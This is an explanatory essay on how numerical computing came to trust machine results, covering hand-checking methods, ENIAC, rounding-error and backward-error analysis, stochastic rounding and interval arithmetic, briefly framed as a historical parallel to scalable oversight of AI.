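# How numerical computing learned to trust machine results nobody could recheck by hand

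## How calculations were checked before computers, and what changed

Numerical computing uses arithmetic to get usable answers to mathematical problems that have no convenient exact solution, such as finding the path of a shell through the air. Until the 1940s people did this arithmetic with pencils, printed tables and desk calculators, and they trusted a long calculation because somebody had done it twice or checked it by hand. The largest calculations on electronic computers soon became too long to check this way. Mathematicians and engineers have since developed other ways to justify trusting a result, including proofs of how much rounding can change it, duplicated hardware and tests of the finished answer, though some of these have failed at great expense.

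Scalable oversight is an area of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor could not do or fully check without help. Numerical analysts faced a narrower version of this problem eighty years ago, and their experience is some evidence about which checks remain reliable when nobody can redo the work.

### An office of human computers

The word "computer" was a job title before it meant a machine. Observatories, telephone companies and armies employed large groups of human computers, many of them women. Such teams remained common until the 1980s, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (2026).

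The Works Progress Administration, a US job-creation agency, opened the Mathematical Tables Project in New York in 1938. Arnold Lowan directed it, and the mathematician Gertrude Blanch planned its calculations. At its height, about 450 people worked there, most with little training in arithmetic. NIST's *Prehistory*, an account by the US standards institute, describes how Blanch's committee split the work. Most people only added, fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two did division. Workers who did not understand negative numbers used black and red pencils instead. They added numbers of the same color, wrote the sum in that color, and handed sheets with mixed pairs to another group.

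In the Mathematical Tables Project, a second group checked finished sheets for errors, according to a US National Security Agency history note of the same name. The project had few adding machines, and its leaders kept them for calculating starting values and verifying results. Other offices had a supervisor called the comparator, who searched the human computers' work for discrepancies, as The Christian Science Monitor explained in a review of a history of the profession.

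Having two people do the same calculation catches errors because they seldom make the same slip in the same place. But it doubles the work, and it does not catch a mistake in the worksheet they both follow.

### Checks cheaper than doing it all again

A much older test, casting out nines, could check a single multiplication. A clerk added the digits of each number, then the digits of the sum, and so on until one digit remained. Because every power of 10 leaves remainder 1 on division by 9, the remaining digit is the number's remainder on division by 9 (counting 9 as 0). In 347 × 28 = 9,716, the factors reduce to 5 and 1, whose product is 5, and 9,716 also reduces to 5. The test would catch the wrong answer 9,726, which reduces to 6, but would miss 9,761, because swapping two digits doesn't change their sum. This was a serious gap, since people often swap digits when copying.

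Table makers had a better method, differencing. Subtract each entry from the next to get the first differences, then do the same to those to get the second differences. For the squares, the first differences are the odd numbers and the second differences are all 2. Here is a table in which someone has copied 16² as 265 instead of 256:

| n | n² as written | Next entry minus this one | Second difference |
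|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 144 | 25 | |
| 13 | 169 | 27 | 2 |
| 14 | 196 | 29 | 2 |
| 15 | 225 | 40 | 11 |
| 16 | 265 | 24 | −16 |
| 17 | 289 | 35 | 11 |
| 18 | 324 | 37 | 2 |
| 19 | 361 | 39 | 2 |
| 20 | 400 | | |

Three second differences differ from 2, by +9, −18 and +9. An error of size e in a single entry always changes the second differences by e, −2e and e, so the checker can tell where the mistake is and how large it is. Here, the entry for 16 is 9 too large.

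The same method works for functions that are not polynomials, but it needs more care. Miller (1950), in *Checking by Differences—I*, used a table of five-decimal logarithms in which log 19 was given as 1.27857, with two digits swapped. A single error affects the fifth differences in the proportions 1, −5, 10, −10, 5, −1. The three largest differences near the mistake were 180, 182 and 89 in size, roughly 10 : 10 : 5. Miller divided their sum, 451, by 25 (10 + 10 + 5) and got 18 units in the last decimal place, the correction needed to give 1.27875.

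This check can miss small mistakes, though. Rounding can put each entry in such a table off by up to half a unit in its last place, and repeated subtraction magnifies these errors. In the sixth differences they can add up to 32 units. Miller calculated that a mistake of up to 2.7 units in the last place might therefore escape a check of the sixth differences. In practice L. J. Comrie, an astronomer who had examined many tables, looked again at any sixth difference above 22, a limit that rounding alone exceeds about one time in a hundred.

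A mistake that affects every entry smoothly is harder to detect. If 7 is added to each square in the table above, all the second differences are still 2. Miller left such systematic mistakes to a later paper, but he opened with a principle that applies to them: a fully satisfactory check should be as independent as possible of the original calculation, in both method and numbers.

The Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms, published in 1941, shows how far an office would go. Roegel (2017), in *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)*, traced its construction. The staff started from a table that Isaac Wolfram, a Dutch artillery officer, had computed over six years and that Schulze had published in 1778. They got the logarithms of further composite numbers by adding those of their factors. For a prime n above 10,009 they used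 its two neighbours:

ln n ≈ ½[ln(n − 1) + ln(n + 1)] + 1/(2n² − 1)

The staff calculated the logarithms to 20 decimal places, differenced the results, rounded them to 16 places and differenced them again. Two of the four volumes covered whole numbers and two covered decimals. The staff derived the decimal logarithms from the whole-number ones by subtracting 4 ln 10. For example, the logarithm of 0.2805 is that of 2,805 minus 4 ln 10. The sum of ten whole-number logarithms therefore had to exceed the sum of the ten matching decimal logarithms by exactly 40 ln 10. This check would expose a slip in subtracting or copying, but not an error carried over from the whole-number logarithms to the decimal ones.

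For the most independent check, the staff compared sums of ten entries with A. J. Thompson's *Logarithmetica Britannica*, a table of base-10 logarithms, which they converted to natural logarithms by multiplying by ln 10. They checked the range from 10,000 to 100,000, except for a stretch that Thompson had not yet published, and found no errors in either table. The project also listed 13 faulty values in Wolfram's old table, most of them apparently misprints.

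According to the NSA account, few if any errors ever came to light in the project's publications. But the project was a favourable case. As Roegel points out, it aimed more to keep people busy than to finish quickly, so it never lacked labour for checking.

The natural way to check the solution to a set of equations was to substitute it back into them. James Wilkinson, who became a leading numerical analyst, recalled in his Turing Award lecture, *Some Comments from a Numerical Analyst* (1970), that during the Second World War he solved twelve equations in twelve unknowns on a desk machine and then substituted his solution into the originals, as he had been trained to do. For n equations, substitution takes n² multiplications, far fewer than the roughly n³/3 needed to solve them by elimination, the usual method. Even so, people could handle only fairly small systems by hand. After the war,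 four people at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, including Alan Turing, shared the work of solving a system of 18 equations.

### Five thousand additions a second

The US Army paid for ENIAC, an electronic computer at the University of Pennsylvania, because its human computers could not keep up with the demand for artillery firing tables. Weik (1961), in *The ENIAC Story*, gives the figures. One addition took 200 millionths of a second. A skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to compute a 60-second trajectory, and ENIAC needed 30 seconds, which makes it 2,400 times as fast. (Estimates of the hand time vary, and Smithsonian magazine puts it at 30 to 40 hours.)

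The gap was wider for simple addition. If a clerk takes ten seconds to add two ten-digit numbers, repeating an hour of ENIAC's additions, done one after another, would take the clerk 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. ENIAC could also do several additions at once, with a peak of 50,000 a second according to Communications of the ACM.

The machine's speed probably mattered more because it did not leave the same paper trail as an office. Ida Rhodes, who worked on the Mathematical Tables Project, remembered Lowan coming back from a demonstration of ENIAC and announcing, "We're finished." ENIAC calculated each value as it needed it instead of looking it up in a table. De Mol and Durand-Richard (2016), in *Calculating Machines and numerical tables*, retell the story as part of a longer shift in which tables moved inside the machine. As a result, many of the intermediate numbers a person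 might have checked by differencing or comparison never appeared on paper. The designers wanted it that way, and in *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann specified a successor that would run without its human operator once a computation had started.

Checking by hand was already becoming inadequate in 1947, when the number theorist Derrick Lehmer and his family had ENIAC to themselves over the Labor Day weekend. For each prime p, they wanted the smallest power of 2 that leaves remainder 1 on division by p. The existing table stopped at 300,000 and had many errors, and correcting and extending it by hand would have taken 10 to 15 years. ENIAC reached 4.5 million. Part of the check was still done by hand, by comparing the machine's list of primes with a printed one, but the results also exposed mistakes in the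 older table. Emma Lehmer used them to extend a table of composite numbers to 200 million. They would have supported a table up to a billion, but the remaining handwork was too much. By 1966 Derrick Lehmer was writing that some tables were too large for anyone to inspect economically, and that the computer should inspect them instead.

Running a calculation twice on one machine is a much weaker check than giving it to two clerks, because the second run uses the same program and the same circuits and drops the same digits in the same places.

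### Rounding, and four other ways to be wrong

Most scientific programs today use floating-point numbers. A floating-point number consists of a fixed number of significant digits multiplied by a power of a base, usually 2. Rounding error is the difference between an exact result and the nearby number the machine stores.

On a decimal machine that keeps four digits, the result of 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 depends on the order of the additions. From left to right, the first sum is 1000.4, which needs five digits, so the machine rounds it to 1000. Adding the second 0.4 gives 1000 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 1000.8 rounds to 1001. Neither answer is exact, even though the machine is working correctly.

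Real machines usually carry about 16 decimal digits, so each rounding error is tiny, but a program may introduce billions of them. These errors may cancel or accumulate, and in 1947 John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine published a pioneering analysis of which to expect. People had rounded too, but they could watch it happen. While working through his twelve equations, Wilkinson saw his coefficients shrink from around 1 to around 0.00004, and he concluded that he could count on six correct figures at best. Someone who sees only a machine's final answer can't notice this loss of accuracy along the way.

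Rounding is only one of five ways in which a machine's result can be wrong. A shell's trajectory can illustrate all of them.

1. Rounding error: the program follows the shell in thousands of short steps, and the digits lost at each step add up.
2. A random fault, meaning a physical failure that strikes one machine and not its identical copies: a vacuum tube dies halfway through the flight. ENIAC had 19,000 tubes, and Weik reports that in its first years at the Army's Aberdeen proving ground it ran only for short periods without error. Designers of some early machines duplicated circuits for this reason.
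3. A design fault, meaning a mistake in a chip, program or specification that is present in every copy made from it: the programmer gives air resistance the wrong sign. (A specification is a statement of what a correct result is, independent of the program that computes it.)
4. Use outside the conditions designed for: the air-resistance figures come from tests on slow shells, and someone runs the program for a fast one.
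5. A wrong model of the world: the equations leave out the rotation of the Earth, which matters at long range.

A second run can reveal the dead tube, but it will repeat the other four mistakes, and so will a second machine of the same make running the same program. The five overlap slightly. A rounding error that is harmless in a one-minute calculation can become serious when somebody leaves the program running for days, and whether to blame the rounding or how the program was used is then partly a matter of taste.

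Engineers also distinguish verification, which means checking that the machine did the calculation correctly, from validation, which means checking that it was the right calculation to do. Verification covers rounding errors, random faults and most design faults. Validation covers wrong models and, usually, use outside the intended conditions, since the program may be doing exactly what its specification requires. Differencing, casting out nines and comparison with another table of the same function are all forms of verification. They could show that a firing table followed from its equations, but the Army had to fire real shells to find out whether the equations described their flight. The laboratory at Aberdeen that computed the tables also collected the experimental data behind them.

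## Error analysis of rounding

In 1943 the statistician Harold Hotelling analysed elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, and concluded that rounding errors might grow so fast that solving n equations would require about 0.6n extra decimal digits. For 1,000 equations that means 600 extra digits in every number, as Bueler (2013) notes in *Review of Turing (1948)*, while desk machines at the time carried 8 or 10 digits.

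Hotelling's concern follows from how elimination works. The solver subtracts multiples of the first equation from the others to remove the first unknown, then uses the second equation to remove the second unknown, and continues until the last equation has only one unknown left. Each round replaces a coefficient a with a − bc/p, where b, c and p also come from the previous round. Relative errors add when numbers multiply or divide, so if b, c and p are each off by 1%, bc/p can be off by about 3%. Dopico (2012) calculates in *Alan Turing and the origins of modern Gaussian elimination* that if errors triple in every round, an initial error of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to 0.7% by 30 equations and to 400 times the correct value by 40. Hotelling's bound on the error quadrupled with each extra equation, which allows for a loss of about 0.6 (log₁₀ 4) of a decimal digit of accuracy per equation.

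Hotelling advised using successive approximation instead, which took much more work. Wilkinson recalled that pessimism peaked in 1946 and was strongest among the more distinguished mathematicians.

Von Neumann and Goldstine published the first thorough analysis of rounding error in *Numerical Inverting of Matrices of High Order* (1947). A matrix here is a table of the coefficients in a set of linear equations, and inverting it amounts to solving those equations for every possible right-hand side. Von Neumann and Goldstine listed four sources of error: the theory behind the equations, the measurements, the use of finite processes in place of infinite ones, and rounding. They chose matrix inversion because it involves a great deal of rounding and little of the other three. A single problem on the computers then being developed might take ten million multiplications, each adding a new rounding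 error.

Von Neumann and Goldstine had to decide how to add up the rounding errors. If each of m roundings is off by at most half a unit in the last place, the total error cannot exceed 0.5m units. If the errors behave like independent random numbers, they partly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.29√m units. For a million roundings, the first method gives 500,000 units and the second gives about 290. The two men admitted that the smaller figure was tempting, but they used the strict bound almost throughout.

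Von Neumann and Goldstine proved strict bounds for positive definite matrices, a symmetric kind that arises in least-squares fitting. For n equations, the error grows only as n² times a ratio that reflects how sensitive the matrix is. To estimate how many digits would be lost, they assumed that matrices met in practice resemble random ones. The error then usually stays below about 2,000n⁴ units in the last place, which means a loss of 8 digits for 15 equations, 10 for 50 and 12 for 150. Hotelling's rule gives losses of 9, 30 and 90 digits. For 1,000 equations, the loss is about 15 digits by their formula and 600 by his.

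They could handle other matrices only by first converting them to positive definite ones. Grcar (1997) argues in *Birthday of Modern Numerical Analysis* that this step, which textbooks sometimes treat as a shortcoming, was a discovery, because the only comparable bound for general matrices found in the following fifty years doubles with each extra equation.

Turing's *Rounding-off Errors in Matrix Processes* (1948) addressed the general case, using a version of elimination now known as partial pivoting, in which the solver reorders the equations at each stage to divide by the largest available coefficient. Turing concluded that errors are normally moderate and that "no exponential build-up need occur". He also gave a matrix for which one error doubles with each extra equation, but he thought a person would have to be very unlucky to meet anything like it. As Dopico points out, Turing's argument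 wrongly assumed that every step adds at most some fixed error, which a machine with a fixed number of digits cannot guarantee if the intermediate numbers become large.

### Residuals that looked too good

Wilkinson already had evidence for Turing's view, although he did not understand it. When he solved his twelve wartime equations, he expected at most six correct figures. He then put the computed answers back into the equations to find the residuals, the differences between the two sides. In the twelfth equation, the two sides agreed to all ten figures he had carried. He took this for a coincidence, but then found the same agreement in the other eleven.

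Wilkinson, Turing and two colleagues solved a set of 18 equations at the National Physical Laboratory. Turing had been convinced that the attempt would fail, but the residuals were around 10⁻¹⁰. To check the answer's accuracy, the group solved the same equations with the residuals on the right-hand side and added the result as a correction. This showed that the first answer had been right to almost six figures, so the residuals had made it look about 10,000 times more accurate than it was. Wilkinson believed that this set Turing thinking again about rounding, and about a year later Turing produced his paper on the subject.

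Wilkinson took longer to see what the residuals meant. In a 2019 article, Hammarling and Higham trace his change of mind to work on Pilot ACE, the laboratory's first electronic computer. He was computing eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix, which aircraft engineers needed to study flutter. After finding each one, he removed it from the matrix, although people generally thought this step was very unstable. His team routinely computed residuals as a check, and the residuals stayed tiny even after many removals. Wilkinson then realised that each computed eigenvalue was exactly right for a slightly different matrix.

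### Backward error and the condition number

The modern form of this idea starts from a simple model of machine arithmetic. If op stands for addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and fl(x op y) for the number that the machine stores, then

fl(x op y) = (x op y)(1 + d), with |d| ≤ u

The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error that one rounding can cause. In ordinary 16-digit arithmetic, u is 2⁻⁵³, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the rounding rules of the IEEE floating-point standard keep the relative error d of each arithmetic operation within u, except at the extremes of the number range. On a decimal machine that keeps four digits, u is 0.0005. Such a machine stores 1000 + 0.4 as 1000, so d is about −0.0004.

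There are two ways to describe that mistake. The forward error is the difference between the computed answer and the exact one, here 0.4. The backward error is the smallest change to the input that would make the computed answer exact. Since (x + y)(1 + d) equals x(1 + d) + y(1 + d), the answer 1000 is the exact sum of 999.60016 and 0.39984, so the machine has correctly added two numbers that each differ from the originals by 0.04%.

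The two errors can be very different in size. Take the equations

x + y = 2

x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

The solution is x = 1, y = 1. Suppose a program returns x = 2, y = 0. These values satisfy the first equation exactly, but they make the left side of the second equation 2 instead of 2.0001. The largest residual is only 0.0001, yet both unknowns are off by 1.

To find the backward error, change the coefficient of x in the second equation from 1 to 1.00005. The wrong answer (2, 0) now solves the system exactly. For any computed answer to any set of linear equations, the smallest relative change to the coefficients that achieves this is

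residual ÷ (size of the matrix × size of the computed answer)

Here, the size of a list of numbers is its largest entry, and the size of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values along a row. In the example, the formula gives 0.0001 ÷ (2.0001 × 2), or about 0.000025. Dopico reports that Wilkinson proved a version of this formula in the 1950s, before he began to develop backward error analysis systematically.

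The large forward error comes from the equations themselves, which describe two nearly parallel lines. With general right-hand sides p and q in place of 2 and 2.0001, the solution is

x = 10,001p − 10,000q

y = −10,000p + 10,000q

A change of 0.0001 in q therefore moves each unknown by 1. These four multipliers form the inverse matrix, whose size is 20,001. The condition number measures how much a small change in the input can change the exact answer. For linear equations, it is the size of the matrix times the size of its inverse, which here is 2.0001 × 20,001, or about 40,000. Numerical analysts call a problem with a large condition number ill-conditioned. Turing introduced the term "condition number", although his definitions used different measures of size.

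A short derivation connects the three quantities. Write the equations as Ax = b, let x̂ be the computed answer, and let E be the smallest change to A that makes x̂ exact, so that (A + E)x̂ = b. Subtracting Ax = b gives A(x̂ − x) = −Ex̂, and multiplying by the inverse gives x̂ − x = −A⁻¹Ex̂. The size of a product is at most the product of the sizes, so, with double bars for size,

‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x̂‖ ≤ (‖A‖ ‖A⁻¹‖) × (‖E‖ / ‖A‖)

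The left side is the forward error relative to the computed answer, and it is at most the condition number times the relative backward error, on the right. People usually divide the forward error by the true answer instead, which makes the bound approximate, but the difference matters little when the error is small. In the example, the bound is 40,000 × 0.000025 = 1, so the error could be as large as the computed answer. The actual error is half that, since it is 1 and the computed answer is 2.

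A condition number of 10,000 can reduce the accuracy of an answer by about four digits. That would explain Wilkinson's puzzle, in which the residuals were good to ten figures but the answers only to six.

### What a small residual certifies

A small residual proves that the computed answer is the exact answer to a nearby problem, whatever method produced it, but the answer may still be far from the true one. In an extreme example from Dopico, with three equations and a condition number of about 10²², the software returned an answer with a relative error of 100% and a relative residual of 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶, about as small as 16-digit arithmetic allows. Bounding the forward error also requires the condition number. Turing remarked that it is hard to judge the accuracy of a solution without inverting the matrix, and inversion takes about three times as many multiplications as solving the equations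 once.

Whether (2, 0) is an acceptable answer depends on where the coefficients came from. If they were measured to three decimal places, a coefficient recorded as 1 could really be 1.00005, and (2, 0) fits the data as well as (1, 1). More careful arithmetic wouldn't help, and the remedy is to measure more precisely or measure something else. If the coefficients are exact by definition, (2, 0) is wrong, and carrying more digits will fix it.

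Backward error analysis changed what people could reasonably ask of a program from an exact answer to one whose backward error is smaller than the uncertainty in the input. Even an input known exactly usually changes a little when the machine stores it, since a number like 1.0001 has no finite expansion in binary. A backward error close to the unit roundoff u is therefore about as small as anyone can expect, and if the answer is still poor, the problem is ill-conditioned.

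Von Neumann and Goldstine had come close to this view in 1947, when they defined an approximate inverse as the exact inverse of a nearby matrix. Grcar credits them with the backward interpretation, while Dopico thinks they mentioned it in passing and missed its importance. According to Hammarling's *James Hardy Wilkinson* (2019), Wilkinson never claimed to have been first, but he developed the theory, above all in a 1963 book. He later rather regretted the book's formal style, which he had adopted to convince pure mathematicians that the subject was rigorous.

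### Wilkinson's theorem and its gap

In 1961 Wilkinson proved the result that textbooks still use for elimination with partial pivoting. In the form that Dopico gives, which ignores terms of order u², the computed solution exactly satisfies a system whose matrix differs from the original by a relative amount of at most

3n³uρ

The growth factor ρ is the largest number that appears during the elimination, divided by the largest coefficient at the start. For 1,000 equations in 16-digit arithmetic with a growth factor of 10, the bound is about 3 parts in a million, so Hotelling's 600 extra digits are unnecessary.

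But ρ can be as large as 2ⁿ⁻¹, and Wilkinson had known since 1954 of matrices that reach this value. The bound becomes useless for these matrices at about 37 equations, so Hotelling was right that errors could grow exponentially. Such matrices almost never occur in practice, and explaining why was still a major unsolved problem when Dopico wrote in 2012. The proof for another method, based on QR factorization, has no such exception, but that method takes more computing, and most people use elimination anyway.

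Confidence in one of the most heavily used algorithms in scientific computing has thus rested partly on decades of experience. This reliance on experience is less worrying because the residual gives the backward error of each answer. Someone who meets a bad matrix can detect the problem with little computation by substituting the answer back into the equations.

### Bounds that grow with the square root of n

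Worst-case bounds are also usually far too pessimistic. A chain of n roundings multiplies a result by n factors of the form (1 + d). Their product differs from 1 by at most nu/(1 − nu), a bound that holds only if nu is below 1. Higham and Mary (2019) observe in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis* that the fastest supercomputers solve systems of around 10⁸ equations, for which the traditional analysis cannot guarantee small residuals, though the residuals are small in practice. The problem is worse in the low-precision formats common in machine learning. In half precision, which keeps about three decimal digits, the bound already fails for a sum of a few thousand terms.

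Wilkinson and others had long used a rule of thumb that replaces n with its square root, because errors of opposite sign partly cancel. Higham and Mary gave it a rigorous basis by assuming that the rounding errors are independent and average zero. The product then differs from 1 by at most about λ√n·u, for any chosen λ, with probability at least about 1 − 2exp(−λ²/2), which is 99.9% for λ = 4. This result holds for any n, whereas earlier ones of this kind required n to be sufficiently large. In their experiments on random and real-life matrices, the new bounds were often much smaller than the old ones and could grow with n at the same rate as the actual errors.

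The table shows how many successive roundings each bound can cover before it stops being informative. The unit roundoffs come from Mary and Higham (2019), the slides for a talk with the same title.

| Format | Unit roundoff u | n at which nu = 1 | n at which 4√n·u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double precision (64 bits) | 2⁻⁵³ | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Single precision (32 bits) | 2⁻²⁴ | 17 million | 2 × 10¹³ |
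| Half precision (16 bits) | 2⁻¹¹ | 2,048 | 262,144 |
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 2⁻⁸ | 256 | 4,096 |
| 8-bit format | 2⁻⁴ | 16 | 16 |

Statistics help a great deal in the 16-bit formats and hardly at all with 8 bits.

The assumptions can also fail, because rounding on most machines is deterministic, so the same operation always produces the same error. *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (El Arar, Fasi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of rounding π to 3.142 and adding it up repeatedly. Every term is too large by 0.00041, so the errors don't cancel, and after 1,000 terms the total is off by 0.41 even if the additions are exact. *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Bhola and Duraisamy, 2024) derives bounds for such cases, allowing for errors whose average is not zero.

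Another remedy is stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random. It would turn π into 3.142 59% of the time and 3.141 the other 41%, so that the average is right. After 1,000 terms, the typical error would be about 0.016. Stochastic rounding also prevents small numbers from being lost. A four-digit machine that rounds to the nearest number can add 0.4 to 1000 forever and still have 1000, but with stochastic rounding each addition has a 40% chance of raising the total by 1.

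Connolly, Higham and Mary, in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis*, proved that errors under stochastic rounding average zero, whatever the earlier errors were. The square-root bound therefore holds for stochastic rounding without further assumptions, whereas *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021) describes it as still only a rule of thumb for ordinary rounding. However, *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) notes that a single stochastic rounding can be off by a full unit in the last place, twice the limit for rounding to nearest.

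Chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Graphcore and Google now support stochastic rounding, mainly for training AI models in 4-bit and 8-bit formats. In their survey, El Arar and colleagues report that it helps with gradients, the estimates of how to adjust each of a model's parameters, because a consistent bias there would push training in the wrong direction. For most other steps of 4-bit training, rounding to nearest works better. Chips also use a limited number of random bits, which brings back a little bias. For sums of n terms, they suggest using about half of log₂ n random bits, or 10 bits for a million terms.

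All of these bounds, strict or probabilistic, require someone to analyse the algorithm beforehand, though interval arithmetic can compute error bounds automatically as a program runs. The bounds also depend on the chip and the program working correctly. If a chip has a design fault that makes some divisions wrong in the fifth digit, |d| ≤ u is false for those divisions, and any bound that relies on them no longer holds. A bound also no longer holds if the program subtracts where it should add. The residual formula does not depend on how the answer was produced, so it can still expose a bad answer if the residual is computed correctly.

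## Interval arithmetic and guaranteed bounds

In interval arithmetic, a computer stores a lower and an upper bound for each quantity, and every operation turns valid bounds into new valid bounds. The final bounds form an enclosure, an interval guaranteed to contain the true value. Any number in that interval differs from the true value by at most the interval's width.

For two intervals [a, b] and [c, d], the rules are

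[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

[a, b] × [c, d] = [smallest, largest] of ac, ad, bc and bd

[a, b] ÷ [c, d] = [a, b] × [1/d, 1/c], if [c, d] does not contain 0

Multiplication needs all four products because negative endpoints can reverse the order. For example, [−1, 2] × [3, 4] is [−4, 8].

The computer must also round the endpoints outward. Suppose a four-digit decimal machine squares [1.414, 1.415]. The exact endpoints are 1.999396 and 2.002225. Rounding each to the nearest four-digit number gives [1.999, 2.002], which leaves out the values above 2.002. Rounding the lower endpoint down and the upper one up gives [1.999, 2.003], which contains every possible value. Most processors can round in either direction, and Kearfott (2015) notes in *The IEEE 754-2008 Floating Point Standard and its Pending Revision* that careful use of this feature gives mathematically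 rigorous bounds.

Bounding an unknown between two numbers is an ancient idea, which Archimedes applied to π, but the general arithmetic came much later. Sunaga set it out in *Theory of an interval algebra and its application to numerical analysis* (1958), which grew out of his master's thesis, according to *60th Anniversary of the Seminal Paper on Interval Analysis and Computations* (Anguelov and Markov, 2018). Ramon Moore developed the same idea independently in the United States and published the book *Interval Analysis* in 1966. Markov (1995) cites both Sunaga and Moore for the definition of the four operations.

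### Three precisions, one wrong answer

A cheaper way to look for rounding error is to repeat the calculation with more digits and trust the digits that agree. In 1988 Siegfried Rump published an example in which this fails badly:

333.75b⁶ + a²(11a²b² − b⁶ − 121b⁴ − 2) + 5.5b⁸ + a/(2b)

with a = 77,617 and b = 33,096. Rump evaluated it on an IBM S/370 mainframe. A post on the SWI-Prolog forum, *Making the case for rational numbers ("Rump example")*, lists the results:

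| Precision | Result |
|---|---|
| Single | 1.172603 |
| Double | 1.1726039400531 |
| Extended | 1.172603940053178 |
| True value | −0.827396059946821 |

The three results agree to the precision printed, but even their sign is wrong. The cause is a hidden relation between the inputs, a² = 5.5b² + 1. Substituting it into the expression cancels everything except −2 + a/(2b). But the terms that cancel are as large as 8 × 10³⁶, so a machine needs about 37 digits to keep the −2, and even the extended format had only about 33. On the S/370, the rounding errors in the huge terms happened to cancel too, so all three runs returned a/(2b).

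That agreement was partly an accident of the hardware. Loh and Walster (2002) report in *Rump's Example Revisited* that many later computers do not reproduce it, and they rewrote the expression so that IEEE 754 arithmetic would produce the same agreement. Cook (2019) ran the original expression in single, double and quadruple precision and got answers that disagreed, including about −1.9 × 10³⁰ in single precision. None of the three formats gives the correct value, according to CERN's programming exercise *FloatingPoint Minilab V2*, but users who see such a large disagreement at least know something is wrong.

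Interval arithmetic gives a warning on either kind of machine. With 16 digits, a term near 10³⁷ is uncertain by about 10²¹, so the final interval is at least that wide. The interval contains the true value, and its width shows that 16 digits are far too few.

### The dependency problem

Intervals can also be wide when nothing has gone wrong. If x lies in [0, 1], the subtraction rule gives x − x = [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0. The rule uses only the endpoints, so it allows the two x's to have different values. Similarly, x(1 − x) becomes [0, 1] × [0, 1] = [0, 1], while the true range is [0, 1/4]. To reach 1, x would have to be 1 in the first factor and 0 in the second.

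The dependency problem is the main weakness of interval arithmetic. The enclosures remain correct, but in a long calculation they can become too wide to be useful.

Sometimes algebra removes the problem. The same function can be written as 1/4 − (x − 1/2)², in which x appears once. Then x − 1/2 lies in [−1/2, 1/2], its square in [0, 1/4], and the result in [0, 1/4], which is the exact range. The program must treat the square as a single operation, since multiplying [−1/2, 1/2] by itself gives [−1/4, 1/4]. Rewriting adds no work at run time, but someone has to find the right form, and for most large formulas none exists.

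Splitting the domain works for any formula built from these operations. For x(1 − x), cutting [0, 1] into n equal pieces (n even), applying the rules to each, and combining the results gives an upper bound of 1/4 + 1/(2n), which is 0.30 with 10 pieces and 0.255 with 100. Each extra digit of accuracy takes ten times as many pieces. Formulas with several variables need far more, since 100 pieces for each of six variables makes 10¹² boxes.

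Taylor models keep track of the dependency instead. The computer stores a polynomial in the input variables plus a small interval that contains the approximation error. For eˣ − 1 − x with x in [0, 0.1], plain interval arithmetic gives about [−0.1, 0.105]. A Taylor model represents eˣ as 1 + x + x²/2 plus a remainder in [0, 0.000185], so the 1 and the x cancel symbolically and the result is [0, 0.0052], very close to the true range. The drawback is the number of coefficients the computer has to update at every operation. A general polynomial of degree 10 in six variables has 8,008 of them.

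### Proving that a solution exists

Besides bounding the result of a formula, interval methods can prove that an equation has a solution in a given region and that the solution is the only one there.

Newton's method improves a guess m for a root of f by moving to m − f(m)/f′(m), where f′ is the slope. The interval version divides by the range of slopes over a whole interval X:

N(X) = m − f(m)/f′(X)

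For f(x) = x² − 2 on X = [1, 2], the midpoint is 1.5, f(1.5) is 0.25, and the slope 2x ranges over [2, 4]. So

N(X) = 1.5 − 0.25/[2, 4] = 1.5 − [0.0625, 0.125] = [1.375, 1.4375]

This interval lies strictly inside [1, 2], which proves that x² − 2 has exactly one root there. There cannot be two, because the slope is positive throughout and f only rises. To see that there is at least one, compare the midpoint with the right-hand end. By the mean value theorem, some slope s in [2, 4] satisfies

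f(2) = f(1.5) + s(2 − 1.5) = s × [2 − (1.5 − 0.25/s)]

The number in round brackets belongs to N(X), so it is below 2, and f(2) must be positive. The same argument at 1 shows that f(1) is negative. Since f is continuous, it has a root between 1 and 2, and the mean value theorem shows that this root lies in N(X).

Repeating the step on [1.375, 1.4375] gives about [1.41406, 1.41442], so two steps shrink the interval's width from 1 to about 0.0004. The test can also rule roots out. On [2, 3], N(X) is about [1.44, 1.79], which does not overlap [2, 3], so [2, 3] contains no root. If N(X) only partly overlaps X, the test cannot confirm a root.

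With several unknowns, people often use a variant named after Krawczyk, which avoids dividing by a range of slopes. Dahne and Šverák (2026), in *Non-uniqueness for the Complex Ginzburg-Landau Equation*, give the general form, with a box for X and a matrix for Y. For one unknown, it is

m − Y f(m) + (1 − Y f′(X))(X − m)

where Y is a rough guess at 1/slope. With Y = 1/3, the example gives [1.25, 1.583], again strictly inside [1, 2]. The function g(x) = x − f(x)/3 sends every point of [1, 2] into that smaller interval, and because its own slope stays between −1/3 and 1/3, it brings any two points at least three times closer together. Such a function has exactly one fixed point, and a fixed point of g is a root of f. The result has to land strictly inside because only then is it certain that g shrinks distances.

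The initial guess needs no justification, because the test relies only on the bounds computed afterwards. The guess can come from ordinary floating-point arithmetic, a neural network or a hunch.

### From the Lorenz attractor to fluid equations

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three short equations whose computed solutions trace a butterfly-shaped figure and never repeat. Tiny differences between solutions grow exponentially, so rounding errors do too, and nobody could prove that the equations themselves had this chaotic attractor until Warwick Tucker did in 1999.

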